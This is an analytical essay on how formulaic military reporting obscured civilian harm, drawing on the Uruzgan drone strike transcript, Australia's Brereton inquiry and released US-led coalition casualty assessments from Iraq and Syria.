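The screeners first reported a child at 05:37. The drone's camera operator did not believe it, and the pilot complained that the screener had not said "possible child". At 07:38 the pilot reported to the controller 21 military-aged males, no females and "two possible children". The controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot reported "potential adolescents", and the camera operator added that a screener agreed. By 07:40 the controller had replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with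 a weapon was "just as dangerous".

The scene had not changed in those two minutes. The controller's question was fair, because a twelve-year-old can fight and the Taliban had recruited children. "Adolescents" may even have been the more exact word. But children in the vehicles were also a sign that the passengers might be families, and nobody drew that conclusion. Once the Americans settled on "adolescents", they discussed the children only as possible fighters.

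The vehicles' route was harder to explain, because at about 06:20 they turned away from the village. The camera operator put this down to "the way the road makes them go" and waited to see whether they would turn back. At 07:08 the controller told the crew that the vehicles were either trying to flank the team and attack it from another side, or continuing west to avoid contact. Both explanations depended on the passengers being fighters. Holder argues that because the rules did not require an immediate threat, the Americans could keep treating the vehicles as an imminent threat for as long as the vehicles might still turn back.

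A reviewer can apply the change test directly here, because an important fact changed while the crew was watching. Driving towards the team had counted as manoeuvring against it, and driving away then counted as possible flanking, so the conclusion stayed the same with only a slight change in the description.

At 08:46 two helicopters attacked and destroyed all three vehicles. Holder puts the vehicles 21 kilometres from the village at that point and, in another passage, 12 kilometres from the team. Within six minutes somebody reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes somebody reported children.

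### What the US investigation criticised

Sources differ on how many people died. Village elders identified 23. According to Holder, the US military's investigators counted 15 or 16. But the announcement of their findings, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* gives about two dozen dead.

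Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in Stars and Stripes, and that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also criticised command posts for failing to analyse the situation, and found that the ground commander had no clear idea who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale believed the crew could have prevented the strike by passing on the screeners' assessments. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

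Yet McHale found no evidence that the strike had broken the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement. According to Holder, the investigation did not seriously examine the controller's part in recasting children as possible combatants, and McHale's report called the controller "the most mature voice on the radio".

One of the remedies U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced was to standardise terminology in training. The crew had misused a standard term by applying "positive identification" to rifles instead of to the target as a whole, and better training could correct that mistake. It would do less about "tactical manoeuvring", because that phrase gives a conclusion and leaves out what the driver did. Even if every crew used it the same way, a superior would still not learn which way the vehicles were going.

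Holder argues that people who need certain findings before they can attack have an incentive to see them, but does not accuse the Americans of knowingly passing off civilians as fighters. Confirmation bias would also explain much of the talk, since everyone involved was convinced from the outset that the passengers were Taliban. The controller's remarks about getting "enough" and being "covered" are harder to explain that way, because they are about what the rules required. The rules also did some good. The team held back from a lethal strike for more than an hour because it had not confirmed a weapon, and observers less sure that the passengers were Taliban might have used that time to work out who they were.

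Holder also cautions that this is a single case and that no comparable record of a drone crew at work was public. Holder suspects that the behaviour was common, partly because the investigators treated most of it as normal and because researchers have seen people in courts, police patrols and halfway houses work towards what the rules require. These are reasons to look for the behaviour in other strikes, but they do not show how often it happened.

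### The Australian inquiry

In Uruzgan, the wording came before the attack and helped cause it. Australian investigators found similar language in reports that soldiers and staff officers wrote afterwards.

The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, 2020) gives the results of a four-year inquiry into the Special Operations Task Group, the Australian special forces in Afghanistan, between 2005 and 2016. Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve general, led the inquiry and found credible information that members of the group had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. In most of the incidents the victims were prisoners, and none involved a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. "Credible information" means reasonable grounds for suspicion, not a finding of guilt.

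The inquiry followed work by Samantha Crompvoets, a sociologist. The head of Australia's special operations command had asked her to study how his force worked with others. In January 2016 she passed on stories of soldiers firing at "squirters", villagers who ran away when helicopters landed, and then making up an excuse, such as that the villagers had been running to their weapons caches. She also had the impression that people's names were added to a list of approved targets after they were dead.

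Crompvoets wrote of "well-crafted reports" that offered a legal justification for what soldiers had done, according to Doherty (2021) in the Guardian article *How the 'good war' went bad*. Doherty, not Crompvoets, wrote that the reports bore "striking, uncanny similarities". Crompvoets's evidence was mostly second-hand. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force explains that only one of her informants described seeing events in person, that she recorded none of the conversations about possible crimes, and that she called the accounts "vague, nameless scenarios". The accounts are a reason to suspect that the same excuses recurred, but they are weak evidence of how closely the written reports matched. Chris Green, a British major who served in Helmand in 2012, told Doherty that special forces across the coalition filed "cut-and-paste reports". However, a British inquiry into killings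 by British special forces had published no findings by September 2026, according to Overton (2026) in *£58m and counting*.

Brereton could test such claims against the records. The inquiry reviewed more than 20,000 documents and interviewed 423 witnesses. It concluded that operational reporting had acquired a "boilerplate" flavour, and that reports were routinely embellished and occasionally fabricated outright. The officers who compiled them did not necessarily know this, because they were working from false accounts. Even innocent and lawful engagements were embellished. The purpose was to show compliance with the rules of engagement before anyone asked, and to avoid attracting the attention of higher headquarters, with which some staff felt they were at war.

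One entry from an operation summary illustrates the style. The staff officer recorded one enemy killed in action, an insurgent who had displayed hostile intent by manoeuvring against the soldiers' cordon. The soldiers tried to stop him with smoke and flares. "Insurgent continued to tactically manoeuvre along aqueduct", the officer wrote, and the soldiers then killed him with small arms.

This entry is only partly boilerplate. The flares and the aqueduct are details of a particular event that an investigator could check. But the words that justify the shooting would fit almost anyone moving near a cordon, including a farmer running home along a ditch. In the lines the inquiry quotes, the officer used the word "insurgent" four times and never mentioned a weapon. A reader cannot tell from those lines how the man's actions differed from those of a frightened civilian.

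That officer was not the only one to use the phrase. Brereton thought that squadron commanders may have sensed that soldiers were exploiting the rules, because so many of the reported enemy dead had been unarmed, or had carried only a pistol, grenade or radio, yet had supposedly been "manoeuvring tactically". In the inquiry's view, sensing this fell well short of knowing or suspecting that soldiers were deliberately killing non-combatants.

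### Stock answers to complaints

After village elders complained about the same killing, an officer carried out a quick assessment, a short internal inquiry to establish the basic facts. The officer concluded that the elders wanted to discredit the coalition and obtain compensation. The commanding officer agreed, and added that a lack of witnesses was typical of insurgent tactics, because insurgents either coerced elders or had their willing support.

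The Predator pilot had reasoned about hidden rifles in much the same way. The elders' lack of witnesses counted against them, but on the commanding officer's theory, any witness they produced would have been suspect too. Probably no evidence from the village could have changed the answer.

Such annotations appeared on so many quick assessments that the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force inferred a general attitude. One legal officer had several times written or endorsed reports that called complaints "absurd" when the complaints later proved to have substance. The assessing officers tended to collect evidence that would refute a complaint and took the soldiers' accounts on trust. As a result, a boilerplate report of a killing could lead to a formulaic dismissal of the complaint about it, and higher headquarters trusted both more than it should have.

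In one part of the task group, intelligence reports did not provide a separate account of events. An intelligence analyst told the inquiry that superiors checked draft intelligence reports for consistency with the operational report before releasing them. If staff edited one report to match the other, the agreement between them is weak evidence that either is accurate. The analyst had noticed that some photographs of the dead did not fit the reported account and had asked for more information, but felt unable to challenge soldiers who had been there.

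### How a known requirement produces matching reports

Legal officers insisted that reports show compliance with the rules of engagement, which Brereton considered quite appropriate in itself. But the requirement "became notorious", and soldiers learned what a report had to contain and supplied it regardless of what had happened.

Two invented shootings illustrate the effect. In one, a man with a rifle runs to a wall from which he can fire on the soldiers, and in the other, an unarmed farmer runs from the helicopters along a ditch. At first the patrols describe what they saw, and headquarters asks why anyone shot the farmer. A legal officer explains, correctly, that a report must show how the person displayed hostile intent. The patrols discover that headquarters asks no further questions when they write "manoeuvred tactically against the cordon". They start to use the phrase for people like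 the rifleman, where it is true but vague, and for people like the farmer, where it is false, so headquarters receives the same description of both.

Some soldiers used the phrase because they had something to hide, and others used it to save themselves trouble over lawful shootings. Its presence in a report therefore did not help to distinguish the lawful shootings from the others.

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force found a similar development in physical evidence. Some soldiers carried "throwdowns", foreign weapons or radios that they placed beside bodies before photographing them. The practice probably began as a dishonest way to avoid questions when somebody they had lawfully killed turned out to be unarmed, and later became a way to conceal deliberate unlawful killings. By 2012 or 2013, some junior commanders at least suspected that soldiers carried throwdowns to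 avoid awkward questions, but the inquiry found that they did not know about the later use.

False reports also depend on readers who cannot or will not check them. Troop commanders usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons, and patrols kept information to themselves. Staff on the base thought it disloyal to doubt soldiers who had risked their lives. Each inquiry officer examined a separate incident, so none could see a pattern. Brereton recommended helmet cameras for special forces and a standing team of specialist investigators.

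The Uruzgan strike suggests that cameras alone don't ensure accurate reporting. The Predator crew had live video for more than three hours and still described families as a manoeuvring force. The recording and transcript became useful when people with no stake in the strike could compare what the crew said with what the video showed. In the Australian operations, commanders often had only the written reports, with no video to check them against.

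Brereton held patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants, overwhelmingly responsible for the killings, and found no evidence that more senior commanders knew of them. Shoebridge (2020), in *Afghanistan inquiry about more than ‘outside the wire’ killings by a few*, put more weight on the paperwork, arguing that soldiers learned from sanitised reports that distorting the record was normal practice, and that this enabled worse misconduct. The people who wrote the reports may have wanted only to protect colleagues they trusted, but the reports provided cover for unlawful killings for years.

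Brereton and Shoebridge differ partly in emphasis. Brereton also found that embellished reporting had contributed indirectly to the crimes, and that knowing how to describe an engagement had helped give soldiers a sense of impunity. Shoebridge's stronger claim, that the reporting enabled the killings, is plausible but harder to establish, because nobody knows what the same patrol commanders would have done if headquarters had questioned their reports.

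### Where proofreading ends

A legal officer served with every rotation of the task group. In at least some rotations, the job included checking reports before they went to higher headquarters. There was good reason to check them, because the task group reported to both Australian and coalition headquarters, whose rules of engagement used some of the same terms with different meanings. But the legal officers' duties do not appear to have been written down. One officer said the role included checking operational reports, and another said it did not.

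The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force found that legal officers had contributed to embellishing the reports. They sometimes put their understanding of events into legal terms, but more typically they explained what a report needed to state. In one case somebody strengthened the case for compliance by inserting words and attributing them to a witness who does not appear to have said them.

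The inquiry did not think that the lawyers had intended to mislead. It called one legal officer's part in shaping a report "not sinister", because the officer had probably done what lawyers conventionally do and put a witness's account into legal language. The same officer had told the inquiry that operational reports were worrying because they lacked specifics. The criticism was sound, but asking for more detail can produce invented detail if the person answering already knows which details will satisfy the lawyer.

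The comparison with ordinary legal work also has a weakness. When a lawyer drafts a statement for court, the witness normally reads and signs it, and the other side can question the witness about it. An operational report may reach headquarters without including the soldier's own words and without an opposing side having questioned the soldier about it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lessons for Legal Advisors from the Brereton Report* (2021), Major Matt Montazzoli, a US Army lawyer, accepts that ghostwriting is implicitly part of a military legal adviser's job, but warns against going from adjusting wording to inventing facts. Soldiers had reused the "magic words" that lawyers added to earlier reports. Montazzoli advises lawyers to return a draft to its author with comments instead of changing it.

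Suppose a soldier's draft reads, "He ran along the ditch after the flares and we shot him." A lawyer who corrects the spelling of "flares" is proofreading. Changing "ran" to "manoeuvred tactically" adds a claim about the man's purpose, though it may look like a change of style. Adding "towards a firing position" supplies a new fact, which the soldier may or may not have seen. One test is whether the edited sentence could be false while the original was true. If it could, the lawyer needs to check the change with the soldier.

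Returning the draft leaves the soldier responsible for any new claim and, if somebody saves the original wording, allows the two versions to be compared. It also takes longer, and Montazzoli warns that soldiers may respond to delays by avoiding legal review altogether. Montazzoli concludes from Brereton that avoiding review could still be better than a hasty review, because an honest report in inexact language is preferable to a misleading one that satisfies the lawyers.

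Legal officers are also under pressure from the units they serve with. Brereton recommended written duty statements making clear that their client is the Commonwealth of Australia, not the task group or its commander. The statements would require them to treat civilian complaints impartially and would prohibit embellishment. A lawyer who sees the unit as the client has a reason to help its reports pass rather than find out whether they are true.

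Under Montazzoli's advice, lawyers don't put words into a report themselves, but soldiers can still learn from them which words to use. Legal officers more typically influenced the Australian reports by explaining what to write, and a comment in the margin is another way to do that. A comment such as "State how he showed hostile intent" gives the soldier the required conclusion, and software that tells users what an entry lacks could do the same. If the lawyer instead writes "What did he do after the flares, and what was in his hands?", the lawyer is asking only for facts. The soldier can answer that the man kept running with empty hands, and the lawyer then has to decide whether that amounts to hostile intent.

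## Proportionality and precaution entries in released casualty files

The Afghan documents mostly concern people whom soldiers reported as fighters, so the writers did not have to explain why any civilian harm was acceptable. Credibility assessments of the US-led coalition's air strikes against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria do address that question. In these assessments, military staff usually summarised the intelligence on the target, the casualties planners had expected and the steps taken to avoid them.

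### The files and the checks on the ground

The military wrote at least 2,866 of these assessments about strikes between September 2014 and January 2018, and *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of them. Reviewers had found 216 of the allegations credible. They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases and identified one possible breach of the rules of engagement, which concerned the procedure for identifying a target. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

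Hathaway and Khan explain that reviewers who accepted an allegation were likely to consider whether the strike had complied with the law, but reviewers who rejected one generally did no legal analysis. Most of the assessments in the set therefore do not address the strike's legality, and these figures do not show that lawyers examined 1,311 strikes and cleared all but one.

Khan and The New York Times compared the files with evidence they gathered themselves. Between late 2016 and June 2021 they visited the sites of 60 incidents the military had accepted and three dozen it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the accepted cases they found the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike. They examined wreckage, collected photographs and video, and checked the casualties against death certificates, identity cards and hospital records.

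The basic facts in the military's and the Times's accounts often matched. About 37% of the accepted allegations came from earlier on-the-ground investigations by journalists or non-governmental organisations, and in those cases the official death tolls roughly agreed with the outside counts. In the other cases, the Times counted nearly twice as many dead as the military. Military reviewers recorded dead or injured children in 27% of accepted cases, while Times reporters found them at 62% of the sites. The reporters were limited to places where they could travel and find witnesses, so these percentages may not hold for the whole set.

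### Children, night attacks and a change of target

In several files, staff recorded a sign that civilians were present and then a reason for discounting it. In March 2016, planners considered bombing a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of West Mosul. Surveillance video had shown ten children playing nearby. According to Hathaway and Khan, the planners classed the children as "transient", or only passing through, and concluded that a night attack would reduce the danger to them. One participant in the target validation meeting disagreed. She believed that the children lived in or near the compound, based on what she knew about where local families let children play.

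The strike went ahead, and reviewers later accepted that it had killed ten children. The Times found that 21 civilians had died. Waiting for darkness, the planners' precaution, made sense only if the children were "transient" and would be elsewhere at night. If the objector was right that they lived in the compound, they would be asleep there, and waiting increased the risk.

The reviewer still concluded that the coalition had "fully complied" with the law of war and had done more than the law required to reduce harm. A commander can make an honest and reasonable mistake about who lives in a building, so the first conclusion may be correct. The second is harder to defend if the extra effort was attacking at night, because the reviewer knew by then that the children had been there at night.

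Planners used similar reasoning about a Mosul hospital in February 2017. They had taken it off the list of protected sites after deciding that civilians had left and that ISIS was using the building as a headquarters. A week before the strike, analysts looked at still images of children "interacting" with the hospital and decided that attacking at night would "alleviate collateral concerns". They used this stock phrase instead of addressing the more useful question of why children were there if civilians had left. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

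In another case from early 2017, planners were about to strike a house in Mosul where they thought ISIS fighters slept when somebody spotted three children on the roof. The planners sent the file back to the targeting team. By the next day, staff had added the children, who probably lived there, to the casualty worksheet and reclassified the house as a weapons factory. Hathaway and Khan explain that a factory was a more valuable target, and that the new classification allowed the strike to proceed without review by a higher authority despite the greater expected harm. The Times later found that twelve civilians had died. Its reporters found no evidence of an ISIS target at the point of impact, although an ISIS sleeping place across the street was undamaged.

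The written reasons responded to the facts under the change test, because staff recorded the children. But staff raised the target's value at the same time, and the decision to strike did not change. New intelligence about a factory may have arrived overnight, and the timing alone does not prove that anyone invented it. A superior who saw only the final worksheet would have found three children weighed against a weapons factory, with no sign that the target had been a place to sleep the day before.

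Some planners also treated missing evidence as neutral or even incriminating, as the Predator pilot had in Uruzgan. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two homes in Mosul, killing four civilians. Observers had seen up to seven men outside a villa and had taken the opening and closing of a gate as a sign of "access control", but nobody had seen a weapon. The reviewer wrote that ISIS fighters did not openly carry weapons, so the absence of weapons "would not have been considered unusual". That may have been true of ISIS, but people in most households don't openly carry weapons either.

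Hathaway and Khan calculate that at least a quarter of all casualties occurred in strikes that raised questions about the proportionality judgment made beforehand. They did not find that all these strikes were unlawful, and the problems ranged from the choice of weapon to mistakes about who was present.

### Tokhar

On 19 July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three ISIS staging areas outside Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. Military investigators later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might also have died. They found no negligence or wrongdoing, and judged existing policies and procedures "sufficient for continued operations".

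When Times reporters visited in December 2018, villagers told them that about 200 people had walked to four houses on the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to shelter from the fighting. The reporters recorded the names of the victims in each house and concluded that more than 120 civilians had died.

According to CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2016), a press release from the campaign's headquarters, nobody had seen civilians at the staging area in the 24 hours before the attack. This is a proper fact-dependent reason because it is specific and checkable, but it conflicts with the villagers' account. If the villagers were right, either the surveillance missed the nightly arrivals or the observers mistook the villagers for fighters.

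The finding about procedures does not help decide between those explanations. Investigators could have called the procedures sufficient whenever staff had followed them, even if the procedures could not detect 200 people in four houses.

### Counting the stock sentences

CJTF-OIR published its results every month, usually with a sentence on each rejected allegation. In the December 2016 release, its staff rejected twelve allegations, eight of them with the same explanation, that the coalition carried out no strikes in the area that day. In six of those eight entries, the sentence is missing its last word and ends "in the geographical." People writing separately would be very unlikely to drop the same word six times, so somebody almost certainly copied the sentence.

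By February 2019 almost all variety had gone. In that month's release, CJTF-OIR rejected 51 allegations using only three sentences:

- 30 entries state that, after a review of strike records, civilian casualties more likely than not did not occur;
- 12 state that the allegation contained too little information about the time, place and details;
- 9 state that there were no coalition strikes in the area.

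An earlier version of the second sentence dates from July 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and sent the coalition many of its allegations, recorded it as referring to insufficient information "on the time, location and details". The 2019 release uses the less natural "of" instead of "on", as does an internal form dated September 2017 that Hathaway and Khan quote. Staff were evidently reusing a standard sentence both inside the military and in public.

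Copied wording does not prove that anyone skipped the checks, since "no strikes in the area" is a factual claim that could be true of nine allegations in one month. But its reliability depends on the strike logs, and at least one assessing officer warned colleagues that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". In 2017, reviewers rejected an allegation about the Al Shifa district of Mosul because they could find no strike there. After receiving another allegation about the same incident, they found the strike and accepted that it had killed ten civilians.

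The sentence that staff used 30 times makes a stronger claim than the explanation at the top of the list. There, CJTF-OIR explains that it had insufficient information to conclude that a strike had probably harmed civilians. In the 30 entries, staff assert that a strike probably had not harmed civilians. A reviewer with no usable video could honestly write the first statement but would have no basis for the second.

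Hathaway and Khan matched several public explanations to the internal files, and found that "insufficient" could describe quite different situations.

| Strike | Public explanation | What the reviewer had found |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity substation, East Mosul, April 2015 | Insufficient evidence of harm to civilians | Harm was possible, but a witness's account of the third bomb did not match the military's records |
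| Al-Bab, Syria, February 2017 | Insufficient information about whether civilians were present or harmed | Three strikes in the area, with no chat logs or video of them |
| Former fire station and bakery, Tabqa, Syria, March 2017 | Insufficient evidence after a review of the strike video | No video of one strike, and two minutes of the other, obscured by heat and smoke |

In the first case the military doubted a witness's account, while in the second it lacked its own records. A member of the public who read only the press releases could not tell the two cases apart. The East Mosul decision also turned out to be wrong. The military accepted the allegation after Khan visited the substation and reported that at least 18 civilians had died.

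One rejected claim comes close to a real change test. In 2017 Airwars reported a strike on a house in the Dhubat district of Mosul, but the military rejected the report for lack of information about the time, place and details. The Times then supplied the exact location and dozens of pages of evidence. The military reopened the case in late 2018 and rejected it again in 2020, saying it had taken no action in that area, although US Air Force specialists had already identified a coalition strike about 30 metres from the coordinates. When new evidence removed the first stock reason, the military replaced it with another.

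### One legal conclusion for every accepted case

The coalition used even more uniform language about legal compliance. In December 2016, CJTF-OIR accepted seven allegations, including Tokhar, and prefaced them with one statement that "all precautions were taken" and the strikes had complied with the law of armed conflict. ABC15's *Anti-ISIS coalition operations have killed at least 624 civilians since 2014* quotes a similar statement from August 2017, which covered another seven cases. The February 2019 release applied it to twelve more.

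In the meantime, somebody had revised the statement, changing "all precautions" to "all feasible precautions" and "the strikes complied" to "the decision to strike complied". Both changes bring the wording closer to the legal rules on attack, but the statement still does not identify a precaution in any of the 26 cases. Since CJTF-OIR applied it to every accepted allegation in these releases, it does not help a reader distinguish a careful strike from a careless one.

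Each case may have had a separate legal review, and a press officer could reasonably summarise 26 favourable reviews in three sentences. But the releases attribute the conclusion to an "investigation" or "the investigation", which suggests a fuller inquiry than most cases received.

### Reviews from one headquarters

The original files contain far more detail than the press releases. Several come from CJFLCC-OIR, the coalition's land forces headquarters, and a reader can tell which parts are standard by comparing them.

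CJFLCC-OIR's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2017) of 4 February cites "a thorough review of all available evidence" and rejects the allegation. Two later reviews, from 26 February and 30 March, use the same phrase and also reject theirs. However, another CJFLCC-OIR review had used it in January to introduce a decision to accept an allegation, so the phrase does not indicate the result. One CJFLCC-OIR review of alleged helicopter attacks in Mosul instead begins by explaining that helicopters had been in action nearby, but that their video showed nothing resembling the alleged events.

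The three reviews from February and March also each have a page for the lawyer and a page for the commander. Each lawyer's page begins with the same two sentences, which state that the lawyer has reviewed the report and the supporting evidence and has reached a finding. The censors removed every finding before release, so the public can compare only the introductions. These pages are good evidence of a template, but they do not show whether the lawyers' reasoning was empty.

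On the commander's page, a general chooses between printed decisions. One is to accept the allegation but order no investigation, "as no additional information could be discovered by further investigation". That reason is printed in advance, although whether more information exists depends on the case. The form had no printed option for declining to investigate for another reason, such as a shortage of staff. The military also rarely tested whether more information could be found. In the 1,311 assessments, Khan found only one visit to the site of a strike and two cases in which the military interviewed witnesses or survivors.

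On 4 February, staff added a fourth option to the form, letting the general reject the allegation but endorse a recommendation by the staff judge advocate. The recommendation is missing from the released file, but the lawyer had evidently asked for something the usual choices did not cover.

The review of 30 March includes a rare explicit statement about proportionality. Surveillance crews looking for a senior ISIS figure had seen five men and a child by a car. They lost sight of the car, and when they found it again they disagreed about who was inside. One screener thought all six people had got in, while others could confirm only two men. The officer with authority to approve the strike accepted the lower figure. CJFLCC-OIR reports that the officer also decided that attacking "would be proportionate" even if the child was in the car.

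It was sensible to consider the worse possibility. But the released pages do not explain what advantage the officer expected from killing the two men, whom the officer believed to be fighters associated with the senior figure. The men had already got out of the car at two stops and got back in, so waiting for a third stop might have given the crews another chance to look for the child. A finding that the child's death would be proportionate does not explain why they could not take this precaution. The missing explanation may be in the redacted text.

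The review of 26 February records an unusual set of facts followed by a standard conclusion. The target was a former school near the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, which the coalition believed ISIS was using to make vehicle bombs. Crews had watched men and some children filling bags there, and a screener asked whether the strike team knew about all the children. Someone then cleared the attack on the ground that civilians were outside the area of expected danger. The aircraft first struck the courtyard to make people nearby leave, so that it could use larger bombs on the building. A later explosion threw debris about a block away, near roughly five civilians, who ran.

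CJFLCC-OIR concludes from this that the coalition had taken precautions to ensure "as far as practicable" that no civilians were in the danger area. That sentence could describe almost any strike. The account above it is much more useful because it shows that one of the precautions was an attack. A lawyer could ask whether a warning by other means was feasible, or whether the first strike endangered people who had been safe until then.

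The same review rejects the allegation partly because there was "no evidence on the face of the strike records" that civilians had died. An assessment of a strike in Mosul on 6 January 2017 uses nearly the same phrase but omits the word "records". The similarity suggests that one reviewer copied another or that both used the same template. In the Mosul case the phrase was accurate but misleading. The video recorded after the strike lasted 82 seconds, and the Pentagon acknowledged in 2020 that 16 civilians had died.

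### Hawija and the risk outside the estimate

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft, following American planning, bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside went off, and the blast spread through an industrial district where displaced families were living in abandoned buildings. US military investigators found that as many as 70 people had died. The planners had expected no civilian deaths and identified a "shed" as the nearest civilian object of concern.

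According to the US investigation, which Hathaway and Khan quote, the Air Force's chief of targets said that targeteers had spent hours "working and reworking" the target to make the collateral damage estimate "executable". Another specialist said that people requesting strikes in the campaign commonly wanted to destroy a building completely but also wanted a low estimate. If the first estimate was too high, they would ask for weapons with smaller effects, even if that meant using more of them.

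Changing the weapon can reduce the harm that the weapon itself causes, but not the quantity of explosives already stored in the factory. Khan lists the inputs to an estimate as civilian movements, population density, the weapon and the type of building. The officer approving the strike was supposed to weigh the danger of secondary explosions separately. The expected toll of zero at Hawija was therefore narrower in scope than the estimate the law requires, which covers the civilian harm that may be expected from the attack as a whole.

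The reassuring estimate also mattered because the Dutch would carry out only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. The planners therefore had a strong reason to keep adjusting what they could measure. Hathaway and Khan point out that it then becomes hard to tell who is responsible. The targeteer can feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate, while the commander can believe that the estimate was sound.

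Secondary explosions are known to be hard to model, so an additional box for them would not have made the blast easy to predict. But with even an entry reading "quantity of explosives unknown, effects could extend beyond the estimate", the Dutch would have known that the estimate of zero did not cover the whole attack. They could then have asked who lived in the district or declined the mission.

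The omission mattered well beyond Hawija. Secondary explosions caused nearly a third of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged, and half of those at the sites the Times visited. At least half of the strikes that set off such explosions at those sites had hit targets, such as bomb factories, where planners could have expected them. In other cases planners could not have expected them, as in March 2017, when a strike on two snipers in the al-Jadida district of Mosul set off explosives that the coalition did not know about and killed more than 100 civilians.

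The forms used after strikes had a similar gap. Khan reports that they had no boxes for particular causes of error, and that the few spaces for causes or lessons were mostly empty or redacted. This made it difficult to count how often secondary explosions had killed people. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, tried to analyse the assessments together for a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but said that almost all the findings were cut from the report.

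In the Netherlands, the strike led to a major investigation and policy changes, according to Airwars (2023). The Dutch Defence Ministry also released a database of every weapon its F-16s used in the campaign. Such a database makes it easier to connect a strike with a later allegation, but it cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded.

### Reviewers who criticised the strike

Some reviewers gave the kind of reasons that the press releases lack. In November 2016 the coalition attacked an ISIS vehicle in Mosul while two civilian cars were passing, and three civilians died. The reviewer explained that the commander had used a larger weapon than necessary to save the more precise ones for later strikes. The reviewer did not think this had broken the law or any policy, but wrote that saving weapons should not be "the predominant factor" when a commander assesses proportionality.

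In that criticism, the reviewer identified the choice, the reason for it and what was wrong with the reason. If the reviewer had recorded only that the strike was lawful, a later planner would have learned nothing about the use of weapons, so compliance with the law is too coarse a measure of a strike record.

A review of strikes on Tabqa in March 2017 was equally specific. The coalition had treated two buildings as ISIS headquarters based on months-old intelligence. The only evidence for the first was a report that an ISIS security chief had visited often. The reviewer found that the intelligence did not establish that ISIS alone used either building, although that claim was part of the reason one of them had been removed from a protected list. The reviewer also considered the video, one minute of the first building and less than two of the second, too short to assess whether civilians were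 there. The reviewer concluded that ten civilians had died.

Another officer came close to applying the change test to the assessment itself while reviewing a February 2017 strike on a suspected bomb factory in Mosul. At first the officer could obtain only a few seconds of video, which showed no casualties. After repeated requests, the officer received a longer recording, which showed that the blast had hit civilians. The officer wrote that without it there "would have been insufficient evidence" to accept the allegation, and recommended that units follow the existing rule on preserving evidence. The case shows unusually directly that a finding of "insufficient evidence" could depend on how persistently a reviewer asked for a file.

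Reviewers could give a careful account of a strike even when they rejected the allegation. The review of 4 February concerned a truck that ISIS fighters were using as they forced 50 to 60 civilians towards Mosul. A screener had warned that three people of unknown age had climbed into the back, but the reviewer found no evidence that anyone in the strike team had acknowledged the warning. The crew fired, saw a child approaching and tried to abort, but it was too late to steer the missile away. Children then got out of the truck and walked off without apparent serious injury. The reviewer rejected the allegation for that reason, but recorded the missed warning clearly enough for other officers to learn from it.

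These cases show that the assessments were not boilerplate throughout. People could still write good reasons within the template, since the truck, the car and the al-Qaim compound all appear in reports with the same layout. Most of the specific material is in the narrative of the strike, while the conclusions about evidence, precautions and law contain most of the standard material.

### The military's reply and the missing pages

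Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, told the Times that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them. He said an honest mistake made with the best available information was not in itself a reason for discipline. He acknowledged that confirmation bias was "a real concern". But he said ISIS fighters lived among civilians and used them as shields, and investigators often could not visit sites in hostile territory. The Pentagon's inspector general had also judged the targeting process sound in a 2021 report.

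Urban's argument about mistakes is legally correct, but it does not excuse a thin record, because an investigator needs the record to tell an honest mistake from a careless one. The obstacles to site visits explain uncertain findings better than confident ones, and they do not explain why reviewers rarely interviewed survivors who had left the area or whom journalists had already found.

Workload probably explains some of the standard wording. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the coalition's assessment team had seven full-time and two part-time members in mid-2017. CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force Operation Inherent Resolve Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (2017) lists 180 open reports, 72 new ones and 304 older allegations from Airwars that June. With more than 550 cases among nine people, some stock sentences were inevitable, and many vague allegations may have deserved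 no more than a sentence.

The released set has serious limits as evidence of what planners thought before a strike. The New York Times obtained fewer than half of the known assessments, and its *The Civilian Casualty Files* warns that some documents are incomplete and that dates and locations may be wrong. Like most released strike records, the set also leaves out strikes that nobody questioned, and reviewers wrote their accounts after the strikes.

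The pages most important for judging proportionality often remain secret. The al-Qaim review had the chat log, the target package and a graphic of the collateral damage estimate attached as exhibits. The military released the five-page report but withheld 31 pages of exhibits, in which a planner may have set out the expected advantage and harm in detail.

### The Baghdadi raid and later reviews

In 2022 the Pentagon announced the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, an overhaul of how it prevents, assesses and responds to civilian harm. The following year, NPR published an internal review that gave some indication of how the military was treating evidence from outsiders. The review concerned the October 2019 raid in Syria in which the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died. During the raid, US aircraft hit a van carrying three men. Barakat Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends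 died. He told NPR that they had been travelling home from work.

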